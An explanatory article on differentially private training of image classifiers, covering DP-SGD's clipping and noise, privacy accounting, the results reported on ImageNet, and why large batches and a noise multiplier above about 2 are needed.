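# Why large-batch differentially private training lags behind non-private training on ImageNet

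## What does differential privacy change in training?

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much the result of a computation may depend on any single record in its input data. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues defined it in 2006 for databases, so that a hospital, for example, could publish the average length of a stay while revealing very little about any one patient. Researchers later applied it to machine learning because a trained model can retain traces of its training examples. Kurakin, Song and colleagues (2022) describe two kinds of attack that exploit these traces in *Toward Training at ImageNet Scale with Differential Privacy*. In membership inference, an attacker determines whether a particular person's record was used to train a model, such as one that detects a disease. In reconstruction, the attacker recovers the record itself, such as a social security number from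 a language model.

Protection against these attacks usually lowers accuracy. The drop is large for image classifiers that learn ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million labelled photographs, from the private data alone. It comes from a few changes to the training procedure that follow from the definition of differential privacy.

### The guarantee

Take two training sets, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them contains one extra example. A randomised training procedure A satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair, in either order, and for every set E of possible trained models,

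Pr[A(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ E] + δ

If δ = 0, including one example in the training set can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. A nonzero δ allows for outcomes that break this limit, and it has to be tiny. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh et al., 2023) describes the worst case, in which a procedure exposes each record outright with probability δ and so exposes δN records on average from a training set of N. The usual advice is therefore to set δ well below 1/N. The best-known ImageNet runs, in *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* (De, Berrada et al., 2022), used δ = 8·10⁻⁷, which is roughly 1/N for that dataset rather than well below it. This is less alarming than the worst case suggests, because the Gaussian noise used in private training does not fail in that all-or-nothing way.

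Most papers on private ImageNet training use ε of about 8, while ε = 1 is a common standard for strong privacy. The factor e^ε is about 2.7 at ε = 1 and about 2,980 at ε = 8. Suppose an attacker tries to tell whether a certain photograph was in the training set, with a false positive rate of 1%. Taken literally, the definition limits the attacker's detection rate to about 2.7% at ε = 1 and 99.97% at ε = 8.

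Real private training gives much stronger protection than that second figure. In *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025) point out that a single (ε, δ) pair omits most of what is known about the noise. When they account for the noise, the highest possible detection rate at 1% false alarms is about 20% for ε = 8 and 1.9% for ε = 1, both at δ = 10⁻⁶. Guessing would give a detection rate of 1%, so a perfect attacker can still do about twenty times better than guessing at ε = 8, but less than twice as well at ε = 1. These are upper limits for a very strong attacker who knows the training algorithm, has the finished model and may even control the rest of the data. Ponomareva and colleagues call ε ≤ 1 a strong guarantee and ε ≤ 10 a reasonable one, but would not rely on the guarantee alone above 10.

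### One update, with and without privacy

A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights w. A loss measures how wrong the network is on an example. The gradient of that loss, written gᵢ for example i, is a vector with one entry per weight, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) draws a batch of B examples, averages their gradients and moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction. The private version, DP-SGD, alters what goes into the average:

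SGD: w ← w − λ · (1/B) · Σ gᵢ

DP-SGD: w ← w − λ · (1/B) · [ Σ clip(gᵢ) + σC · ξ ]

where clip(g) = g · min(1, C/‖g‖)

Here λ is the learning rate, which sets the step size, and ‖g‖ is the length of g. The clipping norm C is the maximum length of one example's gradient after clipping. The vector ξ holds an independent draw from a standard normal distribution for each weight, and the noise multiplier σ sets the size of the noise in units of C.

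DP-SGD adds noise to each update during training because one example's influence on an update is much easier to control than its influence on the final weights. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016), which adapted DP-SGD to deep networks, explains why training normally and adding noise to the weights once at the end fails. Nobody has a useful bound on how much a deep network's final weights depend on one example, and noise large enough for the worst case would ruin the model.

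DP-SGD begins each update by sampling a batch at random, then computes a separate gradient for every example in it. Ordinary training software skips the separate gradients because it needs only their average, which it can compute in one pass. Kurakin and colleagues found that, for the 18-layer image network ResNet-18, going through ImageNet once on eight graphics processors took 555 seconds with DP-SGD and 276 without.

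DP-SGD next clips each example's gradient. If the gradient is longer than C, the algorithm scales it down to length C without changing its direction; otherwise it leaves the gradient unchanged. Non-private training often uses clipping too, for stability, but clipping the averaged gradient is usually enough there, though that does not limit any one example's contribution. DP-SGD has to clip before summing so that adding or removing one example changes the sum by at most C. It then adds noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate, which masks a change of that size. Finally, it divides the noisy sum by B and updates the weights.

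This example shows the arithmetic for a network with two weights and a batch of three examples, with C = 1 and σ = 1.

| Example | Gradient | Length | Clipped gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.8, 0) | 0.8 | (0.8, 0) |
| 2 | (0.3, −0.4) | 0.5 | (0.3, −0.4) |
| 3 | (−3, 4) | 5 | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| Sum | (−1.9, 3.6) | | (0.5, 0.4) |

Ordinary SGD divides the first sum by three to get an average of (−0.63, 1.20). DP-SGD adds noise to the second sum before dividing. If the noise is (−0.7, 1.1), the noisy sum is (−0.2, 1.5) and the average is (−0.07, 0.50). With a learning rate of 0.1, SGD changes the weights by (0.063, −0.120) and DP-SGD changes them by (0.007, −0.050).

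Clipping reduces the effect of dropping the third example on the sum from 5 to exactly 1. But it also changes the sign of the first coordinate, so the clipped average points in a different direction from the true one, as well as being shorter. The noise happened to change the sign back, but another draw might not have. In this batch the noise vector has length 1.3, twice the length of the clipped sum. The noise stays the same size however many examples are in the sum, which is the basic reason private training favours large batches.

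### Sampling, steps and the running total

The standard privacy analysis assumes Poisson sampling: each example enters each batch independently, with probability q = B/N. B is then the expected batch size, and the actual size varies. De and colleagues used B = 16,384 with about 1.27 million training images, so q is about 1.3%, and under Poisson sampling the batch size would have a standard deviation of about 127 images. *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) notes that the algorithm divides by the expected size rather than the actual one, which would depend slightly on whether a given example was present.

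Random sampling strengthens the privacy guarantee because an example can influence only the updates whose batches contain it (*Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, 2026), and an attacker does not know which those are.

Many programs shuffle the dataset and cut it into equal batches, because that is faster, and then report the ε that Poisson sampling would have given. *Scalable DP-SGD* (2024) calls this common practice, and *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) says many large-scale implementations still use shuffling. The difference in ε can be large when the noise is small. Chua and colleagues compared the two methods for a single pass over the data in 10,000 steps, with σ = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶. Poisson sampling gave an ε below 2, and shuffling gave one above 10.9. The ε published for a shuffled run may therefore understate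 the privacy loss.

A step is one update. An epoch is N/B steps, the number that process N examples in expectation, so S steps make SB/N epochs. With the figures above, an epoch is about 78 steps. Under Poisson sampling, about 37% of the images appear in no batch during a given epoch, while others appear twice or more. The distinction between steps and epochs matters when comparing batch sizes, because doubling the batch size at a fixed number of epochs halves the number of steps.

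Every training step accesses the private data again and so uses up some privacy. A property called composition makes it possible to track the total. Steinke (2022) explains in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* that several independent analyses of the same people's data are still private together if each one is private on its own. The guarantee weakens as the number of analyses grows. The crudest way to calculate the total is to add up the ε values and the δ values of all the steps.

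That count is far too pessimistic for thousands of small noisy steps, so practitioners use a privacy accountant, a calculation that turns q, σ and S into ε for a chosen δ. In an example from Abadi and colleagues with q = 1%, σ = 4, 10,000 steps and δ = 10⁻⁵, the best general theorem of the time gave an ε of 9.34. Their accountant proved a tighter bound of 1.26 for the same training run.

Further calculations on a noisy gradient add no privacy loss if they don't use the private data again, because they can't reveal more about the data than the noisy gradient already contains. This property is called post-processing. It means that momentum, adaptive optimisers such as Adam and averaging the weights over time add no privacy loss. The accounting also covers the release of every intermediate model along with the last one. Computing the next gradient does add privacy loss, because it uses the private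 data again. So does tuning, since people usually choose the learning rate and the noise level by training several models and comparing them. De and colleagues leave the privacy loss from that search out of their accounting, so their reported ε covers only the final run.

### Why batch normalisation has to go

Batch normalisation layers rescale the signals inside a network using their mean and variance over the current batch. Until recently, nearly every image network used them. They cannot be used with DP-SGD because they make the network's output for each example depend on the other examples in the batch.

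With batch normalization, removing one image from the batch changes the mean and variance, which changes the gradients of all the other images. Clipping limits each gradient's length to C, but each gradient can still change by as much as 2C. In the worst case, removing one image from a batch of B could change the sum of the gradients by nearly 2BC, while the privacy proof assumes a change of at most C. The batch normalization layer also stores running averages of the mean and variance for use after training, and these are computed from the private images without any noise.

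Ponomareva and colleagues mention that batch normalisation can be repaired by adding noise to its statistics or computing them on public data. The ImageNet studies replaced the layer instead. Kurakin and colleagues switched to group normalisation, which rescales signals within a single image, so that image does not affect the gradients of others. De and colleagues used a "normaliser-free" version of ResNet-50, a 50-layer network. In non-private training this version matches the original's accuracy, so the loss of batch normalisation is unlikely to account for much of the gap in their case.

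### ImageNet and top-1 accuracy

ImageNet-1k, the version used in nearly all this research, comes from an annual image recognition competition that began in 2010. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers built it. ImageNet's download page lists 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images in 1,000 classes. The smallest class has 732 training images and none has more than 1,300, according to ImageNet's page for the challenge. The average is about 1,280, and a private model has to learn each class from about that many examples while masking the contribution of each one. Researchers use these photographs, which are not secret, as a stand-in for sensitive collections that would be about as hard to learn.

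Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the model's first choice of class is correct. Random guessing would score 0.1%. Top-5 accuracy also counts an image as correct if the right class is among the model's five best guesses. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) defines both in terms of errors and, for most of its experiments, uses the validation images as the test set because the labels of the official test images are withheld. De and colleagues do the same. They set aside 10,000 of the 1.28 million training images for tuning and trained on the remaining 1.27 million.

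### Three changes at once

De and colleagues list three differences between DP-SGD and ordinary SGD. DP-SGD clips each example's gradient before averaging, adds Gaussian noise, and can make only a limited number of updates before the privacy budget runs out. The limit on updates is easy to overlook because it does not appear in the update formula. At a given batch size and privacy budget, adding less noise per step reduces the number of steps allowed.

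A private ImageNet run combines clipping, added noise and a limit on training steps, so we can't tell from its final accuracy which of them lowered it. Clipping can change the direction of the average gradient even without noise, and noise would make the gradient less accurate even if every example's gradient norm were already below C. Having to stop early may also lower accuracy, even with perfectly accurate gradients. Separating these effects requires experiments that vary one and hold the others fixed.

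## How far behind is private training on ImageNet?

The gap is about 36 percentage points. A 50-layer network trained only on the private data has reached 39.2% top-1 accuracy at ε = 8, while the same kind of network reaches about 75% without privacy.

### The 2022 results

Kurakin and colleagues found in early 2022 that simply switching an ImageNet network from SGD to DP-SGD gave almost zero accuracy at any reasonable ε. Later papers usually cite their 6.9% accuracy, for ResNet-18 at ε = 13.2. Their ResNet-50 reached 5.0% under the same conditions. A few months later, De and colleagues reached 32.4% with their normaliser-free ResNet-50 (NF-ResNet-50). *TAN Without a Burn* (Sander, Stock and Sablayrolles, 2022) then raised the accuracy of the same network to 36.1% by retuning the training settings, and to 39.2% by also doubling the batch size and taking a quarter as many steps.

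The table gives the history. The last column is the accuracy of the same network, or its closest equivalent, after ordinary training.

| Source | Network | ε | δ | Batch size | Epochs | Top-1 accuracy | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurakin and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 13.2 | 10⁻⁶ | 1,024 | 10 | 6.9% | 70.8% |
| Kurakin and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 10 | 10⁻⁶ | 4,096 | 70 | 20.6% | 70.8% |
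| De and colleagues | NF-ResNet-50 | 8 | 8·10⁻⁷ | 16,384 | about 920 | 32.4% | about 75% |
| Sander and colleagues | NF-ResNet-50 | 8 | 8·10⁻⁷ | 16,384 | about 920 | 36.1% | about 75% |
| Sander and colleagues | NF-ResNet-50 | 8 | 8·10⁻⁷ | 32,768 | about 460 | 39.2% | about 75% |

The epoch counts in the last three rows follow from the batch size and the number of updates. For example, De and colleagues made 71,589 updates with 16,384 images each, or about 923 passes through their 1.27 million training images.

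Measuring progress during 2022 from a starting point of 6.9% accuracy overstates it. De and colleagues compare their 32.4% with that figure, which comes from a ten-epoch run by Kurakin and colleagues. In the same paper, Kurakin and colleagues report 20.6% for a longer run with larger batches and a smaller ε. Measured from there, the improvement is about 12 points rather than 25, although De and colleagues also had a slightly stricter privacy budget. Sander and colleagues list the starting point as 6.2% at ε = 13.2, which looks like a slip, since Kurakin and colleagues report 6.2% for a run with an ε of about 72.

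### Results since 2022

The record has moved little since then, and papers disagree about which result is best. Shanmugam, Barnes and Taylor (2026), in *Spectral Gradient Orthogonalization Improves Differentially Private Training at Scale*, credit the best reported from-scratch result on ImageNet to DiSK, an optimiser that uses a Kalman filter to reduce the noise in the gradients. *DiSK* (2024) reports a test accuracy of 36.89% and calls it a new state of the art, but this is 2.3 points below the 39.2% of Sander and colleagues.

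The confusion may come from the choice of baseline. *DiSK* compares its optimiser with the method of De and colleagues, whose updated code gave a test accuracy of 33.56%, and improves on that by 3.3 points. The paper also reports a validation accuracy of 40%, which is higher than 39.2% but not comparable with the test accuracies in the table. Validation accuracy was about three points higher than test accuracy both with and without the new optimiser.

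*DP-MicroAdam* (Hudişteanu, Kalinin and Cyffers, 2025) came closer to the record, reaching 38.1% accuracy at ε = 8 and δ = 8·10⁻⁷ with a private version of a memory-saving optimiser. It trained WRN-16-4, a 16-layer network better known from work on much smaller images. The paper, from November 2025, places this result slightly below the state of the art, which it gives as 39.2%. Sander and colleagues had published that figure three years earlier.

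### Choosing the ordinary network to compare with

The size of the gap depends on the non-private baseline, and the fair baseline is the same network trained without privacy. De and colleagues cite 91.0% as the best ImageNet accuracy of any kind in 2022. Using that figure would widen the gap by about 16 points for reasons unrelated to privacy.

Kurakin and colleagues write in their abstract that ResNet-18 can reach 75% accuracy without privacy. But their table of non-private runs gives 70.8% for ResNet-18 after 90 epochs and 75.3% for ResNet-50, so the abstract seems to quote the larger network's accuracy. Measured against 70.8%, their best private run from scratch is about 50 points behind, rather than 54.

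NF-ResNet-50 reaches 39.2% with private training. Without privacy it matches the ordinary ResNet-50, so the closest comparison is the 75.3% that Kurakin and colleagues measured for ResNet-50. The gap is about 36 points, though a different training recipe would change the 75.3% somewhat.

The gap is harder to estimate for WRN-16-4, the network Hudişteanu and colleagues trained to 38.1%. They describe the network behind the 39.2% result as larger, and their smaller one would probably score below 75% on ImageNet without privacy. If so, the 37-point gap between their result and an ordinary ResNet-50 is partly due to the choice of network, and privacy accounts for less than the full 37 points.

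The ordinary networks also needed far less training. Kurakin and colleagues got 62.1% from a non-private ResNet-50 after 10 epochs, 23 points more than the best private run reached after about 460 epochs. At their batch size of 1,024, those 10 epochs amount to about 12,500 updates, while the private run made 18,000. Each private update must therefore have improved the network less, since a shortage of updates can't explain the gap by itself.

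### The search for good settings

DP-SGD is sensitive to its settings, and none of the three 2022 papers charges the search for good ones to the privacy budget.

The hyperparameter searches differed a lot in size. Kurakin and colleagues tried six learning rates for the 6.9% result and seven for the 20.6% one. They acknowledge that their tuning procedure does not preserve privacy, because it includes training runs without noise. De and colleagues made only a very limited sweep of the learning rate and noise level on ImageNet, because each run took so much compute.

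Sander and colleagues searched more widely. Their options for the learning rate and two momentum settings alone make 150 combinations, and they also compared ways of averaging the weights and altering the images. This was feasible because they ran the search with batches of 128 instead of 16,384 and reduced the noise in proportion. The noise multiplier in those trial runs was about 0.02 instead of 2.5, which is far too small for a meaningful privacy guarantee, so in effect they chose the private model's settings by training non-private models on the same photographs.

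They defend leaving the search out by citing a common assumption that a few settings carry too little information about the data to cause any observable loss of privacy. That is plausible for something like a learning rate, but it isn't a proof. Suppose a search picks a learning rate of 8 when a certain photograph is in the dataset and 4 when it is not. A learning rate of 8 then reveals that the photograph was there, even though it is only one number.

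Counting every run in the hyperparameter search toward the privacy budget would raise ε substantially. Sander and colleagues derive an approximation that gives a combined ε of about 32 for ten runs like their best one. The total can be lower if only the selected model is released and the other nine stay secret, and they point to a 2019 method by Liu and Talwar for accounting for this selection properly.

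A hyperparameter search on ImageNet harms nobody because the photographs are public. A hospital would have to count the search against its privacy budget or, as Sander and colleagues recommend, tune on a similar public dataset. They also concede that their procedure can't be used where non-private training on the sensitive data is forbidden. The 39.2% accuracy is best read as what DP-SGD can achieve when someone already knows good settings.

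There is some evidence that a large search isn't essential. Hudişteanu and colleagues used the Adam optimiser's standard settings and a clipping norm of 1, and came within about a point of the record. But they still had to choose a network, a batch size and a number of steps.

### Single runs

The accuracies of 32.4% and 39.2% each come from one training run. Random variation between runs is probably small. When De and colleagues repeated their training five times on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes, the standard deviation of the accuracy was between 0.2 and 0.8 points. The choice of test images adds only about 0.2 points of standard error, because the ImageNet test set has 50,000 images.

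Differences between implementations matter more. De and colleagues reported 32.4% for their method, Sander and colleagues got 30.2% when they tried to reproduce it, and *DiSK* reports 33.56% for the updated code. These results for nominally the same method differ by more than three points, about as much as the improvement that *DiSK* reports over its own baseline. This spread is also larger than the difference between 38.1% and 39.2%, so the ranking of the top results is not secure. It does not cast the same doubt on a gap of 36 points, which is about ten times as large.

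### What ε = 8 allows

These results are all at ε = 8. At that level the (ε, δ) pair alone rules out very little, although the noise protects better than the pair implies. De and colleagues also shuffled their data but calculated ε as if they had used Poisson sampling, so even the value of 8 is not strictly proved.

They also tested an attack. They trained hundreds of thousands of small networks on 60,000 handwritten digits, with and without one extra blank image, and checked whether they could tell from the loss on the blank image if it had been in the training set. The detection rate exceeded the false positive rate by 6 percentage points at ε = 1 and by 31 at ε = 8. With only 100 digits in the training set, the gap at ε = 8 rose to 67 points. The conditions were deliberately easy for the attacker, but the results show that privacy is measurably weaker at ε = 8 than at ε = 1.

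The 36-point gap on ImageNet understates the accuracy lost under strong privacy, because a stricter budget would widen it. De and colleagues report from-scratch ImageNet accuracy only at ε = 8, but on CIFAR-10 their 40-layer network fell from 81.4% at ε = 8 to 56.4% at ε = 1. The same network exceeds 95% without privacy, so its gap grew from about 14 points to about 39. On ImageNet, Kurakin and colleagues got 17.8% from ResNet-18 at ε = 71.5 and 7.6% at ε = 4.57, both after 90 epochs.

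### Is ImageNet the right test?

Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, question how well such results carry over to situations in which people need privacy. ImageNet and CIFAR-10 mostly show everyday objects, and a method that works on them may not work on medical scans. Many researchers also pre-train on public images that resemble the private ones, and they use such different public datasets that their results are not comparable. A tighter privacy accountant can also make an old training run look better without any change to the model.

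Differences in privacy accounting do not explain the increase in ImageNet accuracy from 32.4% to 39.2% in 2022. De et al. and Sander et al. used different accountants, but they got ε values of 8.0 and 7.97 for almost identical settings (batches of 16,384, a noise multiplier of 2.5 and about 72,000 steps).

The objection about datasets is stronger, and Mokhtari and colleagues tested it. They applied the series of changes that had raised De and colleagues' validation accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 50.8% to 79.7% to chest X-rays and retinal photographs, with mixed results. Increasing the batch size from 1,024 to 4,096 helped in 80% of the X-ray experiments but not on the smaller retinal dataset, perhaps because training for a fixed number of epochs left too few updates. Most of these experiments trained a small classifier on fixed image features, so they are weak evidence about training a whole network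 from scratch.

Their retinal results also show that private and non-private models can score close together when both are poor. A network trained from scratch had an AUC of 57.7 at ε = 8 and 62.0 without privacy, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The gap is only about four points, but neither model is very useful. The best non-private system, which was pre-trained on public data, scores 95.1.

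Mokhtari and colleagues propose two medical datasets, CheXpert (224,316 chest X-rays) and EyePACS (35,126 retinal photographs for training), as new benchmarks. Researchers would report results at ε = 1, 3, 5 and 8, name the privacy accountant they used, and compete in categories based on the public data they used. A public leaderboard lists the results and marks each one as unverified until someone else reproduces it and checks the privacy proof.

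They would reserve ImageNet for training from scratch, to track how far private training is behind. They set δ to the largest power of ten that does not exceed 1/N, which is 10⁻⁷ for ImageNet. Every run in the table above used a larger δ. Recalculating the record 39.2% result at δ = 10⁻⁷ would raise its ε from 8 to roughly 8.5, by Sander and colleagues' approximation, so that run would need slightly more noise to stay at ε = 8.

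## Why does private training need such large batches?

The noise in DP-SGD does not grow with the batch, so dividing the noisy sum by the batch size B leaves noise with a standard deviation of σC/B on each weight. In units of the clipping norm C, this is σ/B, the effective noise. De and colleagues trained with σ = 2.5 and B = 16,384, so their effective noise was about 0.00015. With the same σ and a batch of 256, a common size in ordinary training, it would have been 64 times as large.

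Lowering σ would reduce the effective noise just as well without extra computation, but it uses up the privacy budget, and does so extremely fast once σ falls below a certain point.

### How ε depends on the batch size, the noise and the steps

Sander and colleagues derived a short formula that shows what each setting costs. They begin with a model that has a single weight and assume that every example's gradient has length C after clipping. An example that enters a batch then adds C/B to the average gradient. It enters each batch with probability q = B/N, so over S steps it contributes S · q · C/B = SC/N on average. The noise in one step has variance σ²C²/B², and because the steps are independent, the variances add up to Sσ²C²/B². The squared contribution divided by twice the total noise variance is

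η² = (SC/N)² / (2Sσ²C²/B²) = q²S/(2σ²)

η is the individual signal-to-noise ratio, which measures how far one example stands out from the noise over the whole run. Its inverse is the total amount of noise (TAN), from which the paper takes its title. The factor of two simplifies the next step.

To get from η to ε, they use Rényi differential privacy, a way of measuring the difference between training with and without one example. It is convenient because the privacy losses of successive steps simply add up. The measure has an adjustable parameter α, greater than 1, and larger values give more weight to rare but revealing outcomes. When σ is large enough, one step costs about αq²/(2σ²), so S steps cost αη². Converting the total to an (ε, δ) guarantee adds ln(1/δ)/(α − 1). The best bound comes from the α that makes the sum smallest, which is 1 + √ln(1/δ)/η, and the result is

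ε ≈ η² + 2η√ln(1/δ)

For the ImageNet run, take N = 1.28 million, B = 16,384, σ = 2.5, S = 72,000 and δ = 8·10⁻⁷:

- q = 16,384 / 1,280,000 = 0.0128
- η² = 0.0128² × 72,000 / (2 × 2.5²) = 0.94, so η = 0.97
- √ln(1/δ) = √14.04 = 3.75
- ε ≈ 0.94 + 2 × 0.97 × 3.75 ≈ 8.2

The full calculation by Sander and colleagues gives 7.97, so the approximation is about 3% too high here.

In the formula, doubling B doubles q and so quadruples q². Dividing S by four cancels that and keeps ε the same. With B = 32,768 and S = 18,000, η² is again 0.94, and the full calculation gives an ε of 8.00. The second run has half the effective noise in each update but a quarter as many updates, so it processes half as many images in total, about 460 epochs' worth instead of 920. This change raised accuracy from 36.1% to 39.2%.

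Doubling B without reducing S is a different matter. Keeping η fixed then means doubling σ as well, and σ/B does not change. Rearranging the formula for η shows this in general:

σ/B = √(S/2) / (ηN)

In this formula, the effective noise for a given privacy budget depends on the number of steps and the size of the dataset, but not on the batch size. A larger batch therefore doesn't reduce the noise unless the run also becomes shorter. However, the formula fails when σ is small. It implies that a batch of 128 could be as private as one of 16,384 with the same number of steps and the same noise in each average gradient, when the smaller batch would actually provide almost no privacy.

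### The privacy wall

Sander and colleagues found the limit numerically by varying σ, adjusting q to keep η constant, and calculating ε each time. The value of ε stayed flat as long as σ was above about 2 and climbed steeply below that. They call this the "privacy wall" and say σ must be at least about 0.5 to give any meaningful privacy. The threshold of 2 is an unproven rule of thumb.

Privacy protection weakens sharply when the noise is too low because random sampling protects an example only while an attacker can't tell which batches it was in. An example can shift the summed gradient by at most C, and the noise has a standard deviation of σC. At σ = 2.5, the largest shift is 0.4 standard deviations, which is hard to notice in any one update. At σ = 0.4, it is 2.5 standard deviations, so an attacker can begin to tell from the updates which batches included the example.

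A 2020 approximation by Bu and colleagues, which Sander and colleagues cite, shows how fast this happens. It uses e^(1/σ²) − 1 in place of the 1/σ² in the formula for η². At σ = 2.5 the two terms are nearly equal, with e^(1/σ²) − 1 at 0.17 and 1/σ² at 0.16. At σ = 0.5 they are 54 and 4, and at σ = 0.25 they are 8.9 million and 16.

Some of the earliest ImageNet runs were well below the threshold. Kurakin and colleagues trained ResNet-18 at several noise levels for ten epochs (12,500 steps) with batches of 1,024. The table compares their reported ε with the ε the formula gives for the same settings.

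| σ | ε from the formula | ε reported | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 0.85 | 4.6 | 3.7% |
| 0.42 | 1.1 | 13.2 | 6.9% |
| 0.28 | 1.7 | 71 | 11.3% |

Under the formula, halving σ from 0.56 to 0.28 should roughly double ε, but the reported ε rose fifteenfold. A tighter accountant might lower the reported values a little. In an example from Chua and colleagues with σ = 0.5, an accountant based on Rényi differential privacy gives an ε of 3.43 and a newer one gives 1.96. A reduction of that size would still leave all three reported values far above the formula's.

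With batches of 1,024, the run that reached 6.9% accuracy had an effective noise of 0.00041, 2.7 times that in De and colleagues' run. Its privacy guarantee was also weaker, even though it made only about a sixth as many updates.

Sander and colleagues believe that the steep rise in ε is real and that better accounting will not remove it. The privacy definition used here assumes that the attacker sees every update, as can happen when many devices train a model together. Someone who sees only the finished model may learn less, but this has been proved only for convex models, which are much simpler than deep networks. *Scalable DP-SGD* cites a 2024 result by Annamalai showing that, with Poisson sampling, hiding the intermediate models does not improve the guarantee in general, so any improvement would need extra assumptions about the loss.

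The wall largely explains why batches must hold tens of thousands of images. At ε of about 8 and 72,000 steps, the formula gives an effective noise of 0.00015, so B must be at least about 13,000 for σ to reach 2. At 18,000 steps, the effective noise is half as large, so B must be at least about 26,000. Sander and colleagues used two batch sizes, 16,384 and 32,768, which are a little above these thresholds.

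A stricter budget lowers the threshold. At ε = 1 and 72,000 steps, the effective noise has to be about 0.0011, so σ reaches 2 at a batch size of only about 1,800, but the gradients are then more than seven times as noisy as at ε = 8. A batch size of 16,384 would need a σ of about 18.5.

The best private models in several fields use a σ between 2 and 4, and Sander and colleagues offer an explanation. If σ is below 2, doubling both σ and B greatly reduces ε while keeping the effective noise the same. If σ is above 4, halving both cuts the computation in half and hardly changes ε. Researchers who tried many combinations of batch size and noise at a fixed budget would therefore tend to end up in this range, even without knowing why.

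### Larger batches at the same effective noise

Kurakin and colleagues demonstrated the benefit on ImageNet. They increased the batch size 64-fold and raised σ in proportion, which kept σ/B constant. They also kept the number of steps at 12,500, so larger batches meant more epochs.

| Batch size | Epochs | σ | Top-1 accuracy | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 10 | 0.0028 | 56.0% | 9.8·10⁸ |
| 4,096 | 40 | 0.011 | 57.5% | 6.1·10⁷ |
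| 16,384 | 160 | 0.045 | 57.9% | 3.5·10⁶ |
| 65,536 | 640 | 0.18 | 57.2% | 6.7·10⁴ |

Accuracy stays near 57% while ε falls by a factor of almost 15,000. All four runs have the same η, so the formula gives an ε of about 670 for each. The reported values approach that figure as σ rises. In the last row, ε is still 100 times higher than the formula's value because σ is only 0.18. At this η, σ would reach 2 only with a batch of about 724,000 images, more than half of ImageNet.

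Even an ε of 670 would be useless in practice. The experiment shows that a larger batch can give a much lower ε at the same accuracy, but none of the models it compares is private. Kurakin and colleagues also report a comparison with more noise, in which a ResNet-18 trained for ten epochs with batches of 16,384 reached 5.8% accuracy at an ε of 220,000. Increasing the batch to about a million images and training for 640 epochs, which kept the number of steps the same, gave 6.2% at an ε of about 72. That ε is roughly 3,000 times smaller, but the guarantee is still weak and the accuracy is very low.

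When σ/B and S are fixed, accuracy barely changes with batch size in the table, and Sander and colleagues found slightly lower accuracy with larger batches on ImageNet. Larger batches do lower ε, however. A researcher can then use the saved privacy budget to reduce the noise or train for more steps, which is how larger batches lead to better models.

### What a proof adds to the rule of thumb

The formula for η rests on an approximation that Sander and colleagues checked numerically. Räisä, Jälkö and Honkela (2024), in *Subsampling is not Magic*, proved a closely related result. They looked at the total variance of the gradient that DP-SGD uses, which has two sources. One is the random choice of examples and the other is the added noise. If the noisy sum is divided by q to estimate the sum over the whole dataset, the variance for any one weight is

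[(1 − q)/q] · Σ gᵢ² + (σC/q)²

Here gᵢ is the entry for that weight in example i's clipped gradient, and the sum runs over all N examples. The left term is the sampling variance. It falls as q rises and disappears at q = 1, when every batch contains the whole dataset. Doubling the batch size from 16,384 to 32,768 roughly halves it. The right term comes from the added noise. Since B = qN, σ/q is σ/B times the dataset size N.

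A larger q has two opposing effects on the part due to noise. It reduces the protection from random sampling, so σ has to rise to keep the same ε and δ, but the algorithm also divides the noise by this larger q. Räisä and colleagues proved that these effects cancel in the limit of many steps, where σ becomes exactly proportional to q and the effective noise no longer depends on the batch size.

The proof treats the run as S noisy releases of a single example's contribution, which is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise. To stay within a fixed privacy budget as S grows, σ² has to grow at least in proportion to S. The random sampling of the example adds a variance of only q(1 − q), which soon becomes negligible beside σ². Each release therefore becomes more like a constant contribution of q plus Gaussian noise. Dividing by q turns this into a contribution of 1 plus noise of standard deviation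 σ/q, so σ/q alone determines the privacy of the run. Räisä and colleagues show that the difference between the real run and this simplified one vanishes as S grows, even when added up over all the steps.

Several earlier papers, including the one by Sander and colleagues, used this proportionality as a rule of thumb. It also appeared in calculations with Rényi differential privacy, but those give only upper limits on ε, and a pattern in an upper limit may not hold for the true value. The new proof applies to the smallest δ that a run satisfies at a given ε, so the pattern isn't a side effect of loose accounting.

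The theorem describes the limit of infinitely many steps, but real runs have tens of thousands. Räisä and colleagues therefore used a numerical accountant to calculate σ/q for a range of budgets and run lengths, at δ = 10⁻⁵. The ratio was always above its limit, and furthest above it when q was smallest. It approached the limit sooner for smaller values of ε, which need more noise. In these calculations, a larger batch reduced the sampling variance and, when σ/q was still noticeably above its limit, the effective noise as well. The second effect is the same penalty for a small σ that Sander and colleagues call the privacy wall.

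They also studied the opposite extreme, a single step. There they proved that σ/q falls as q rises whenever

σ² > 1 / (2 ln[(e^ε − 1 + q)/q])

They conjectured that this condition holds if ε and q are both at least 4δ. Kalinin (2024), in *Notes on Sampled Gaussian Mechanism*, proved the conjecture and showed that the 4 could be lowered to about 3.83 but no further. ImageNet runs easily meet the requirement, since their q of about 0.01 is thousands of times larger than 4δ. For any finite number of steps greater than one, the evidence is still numerical.

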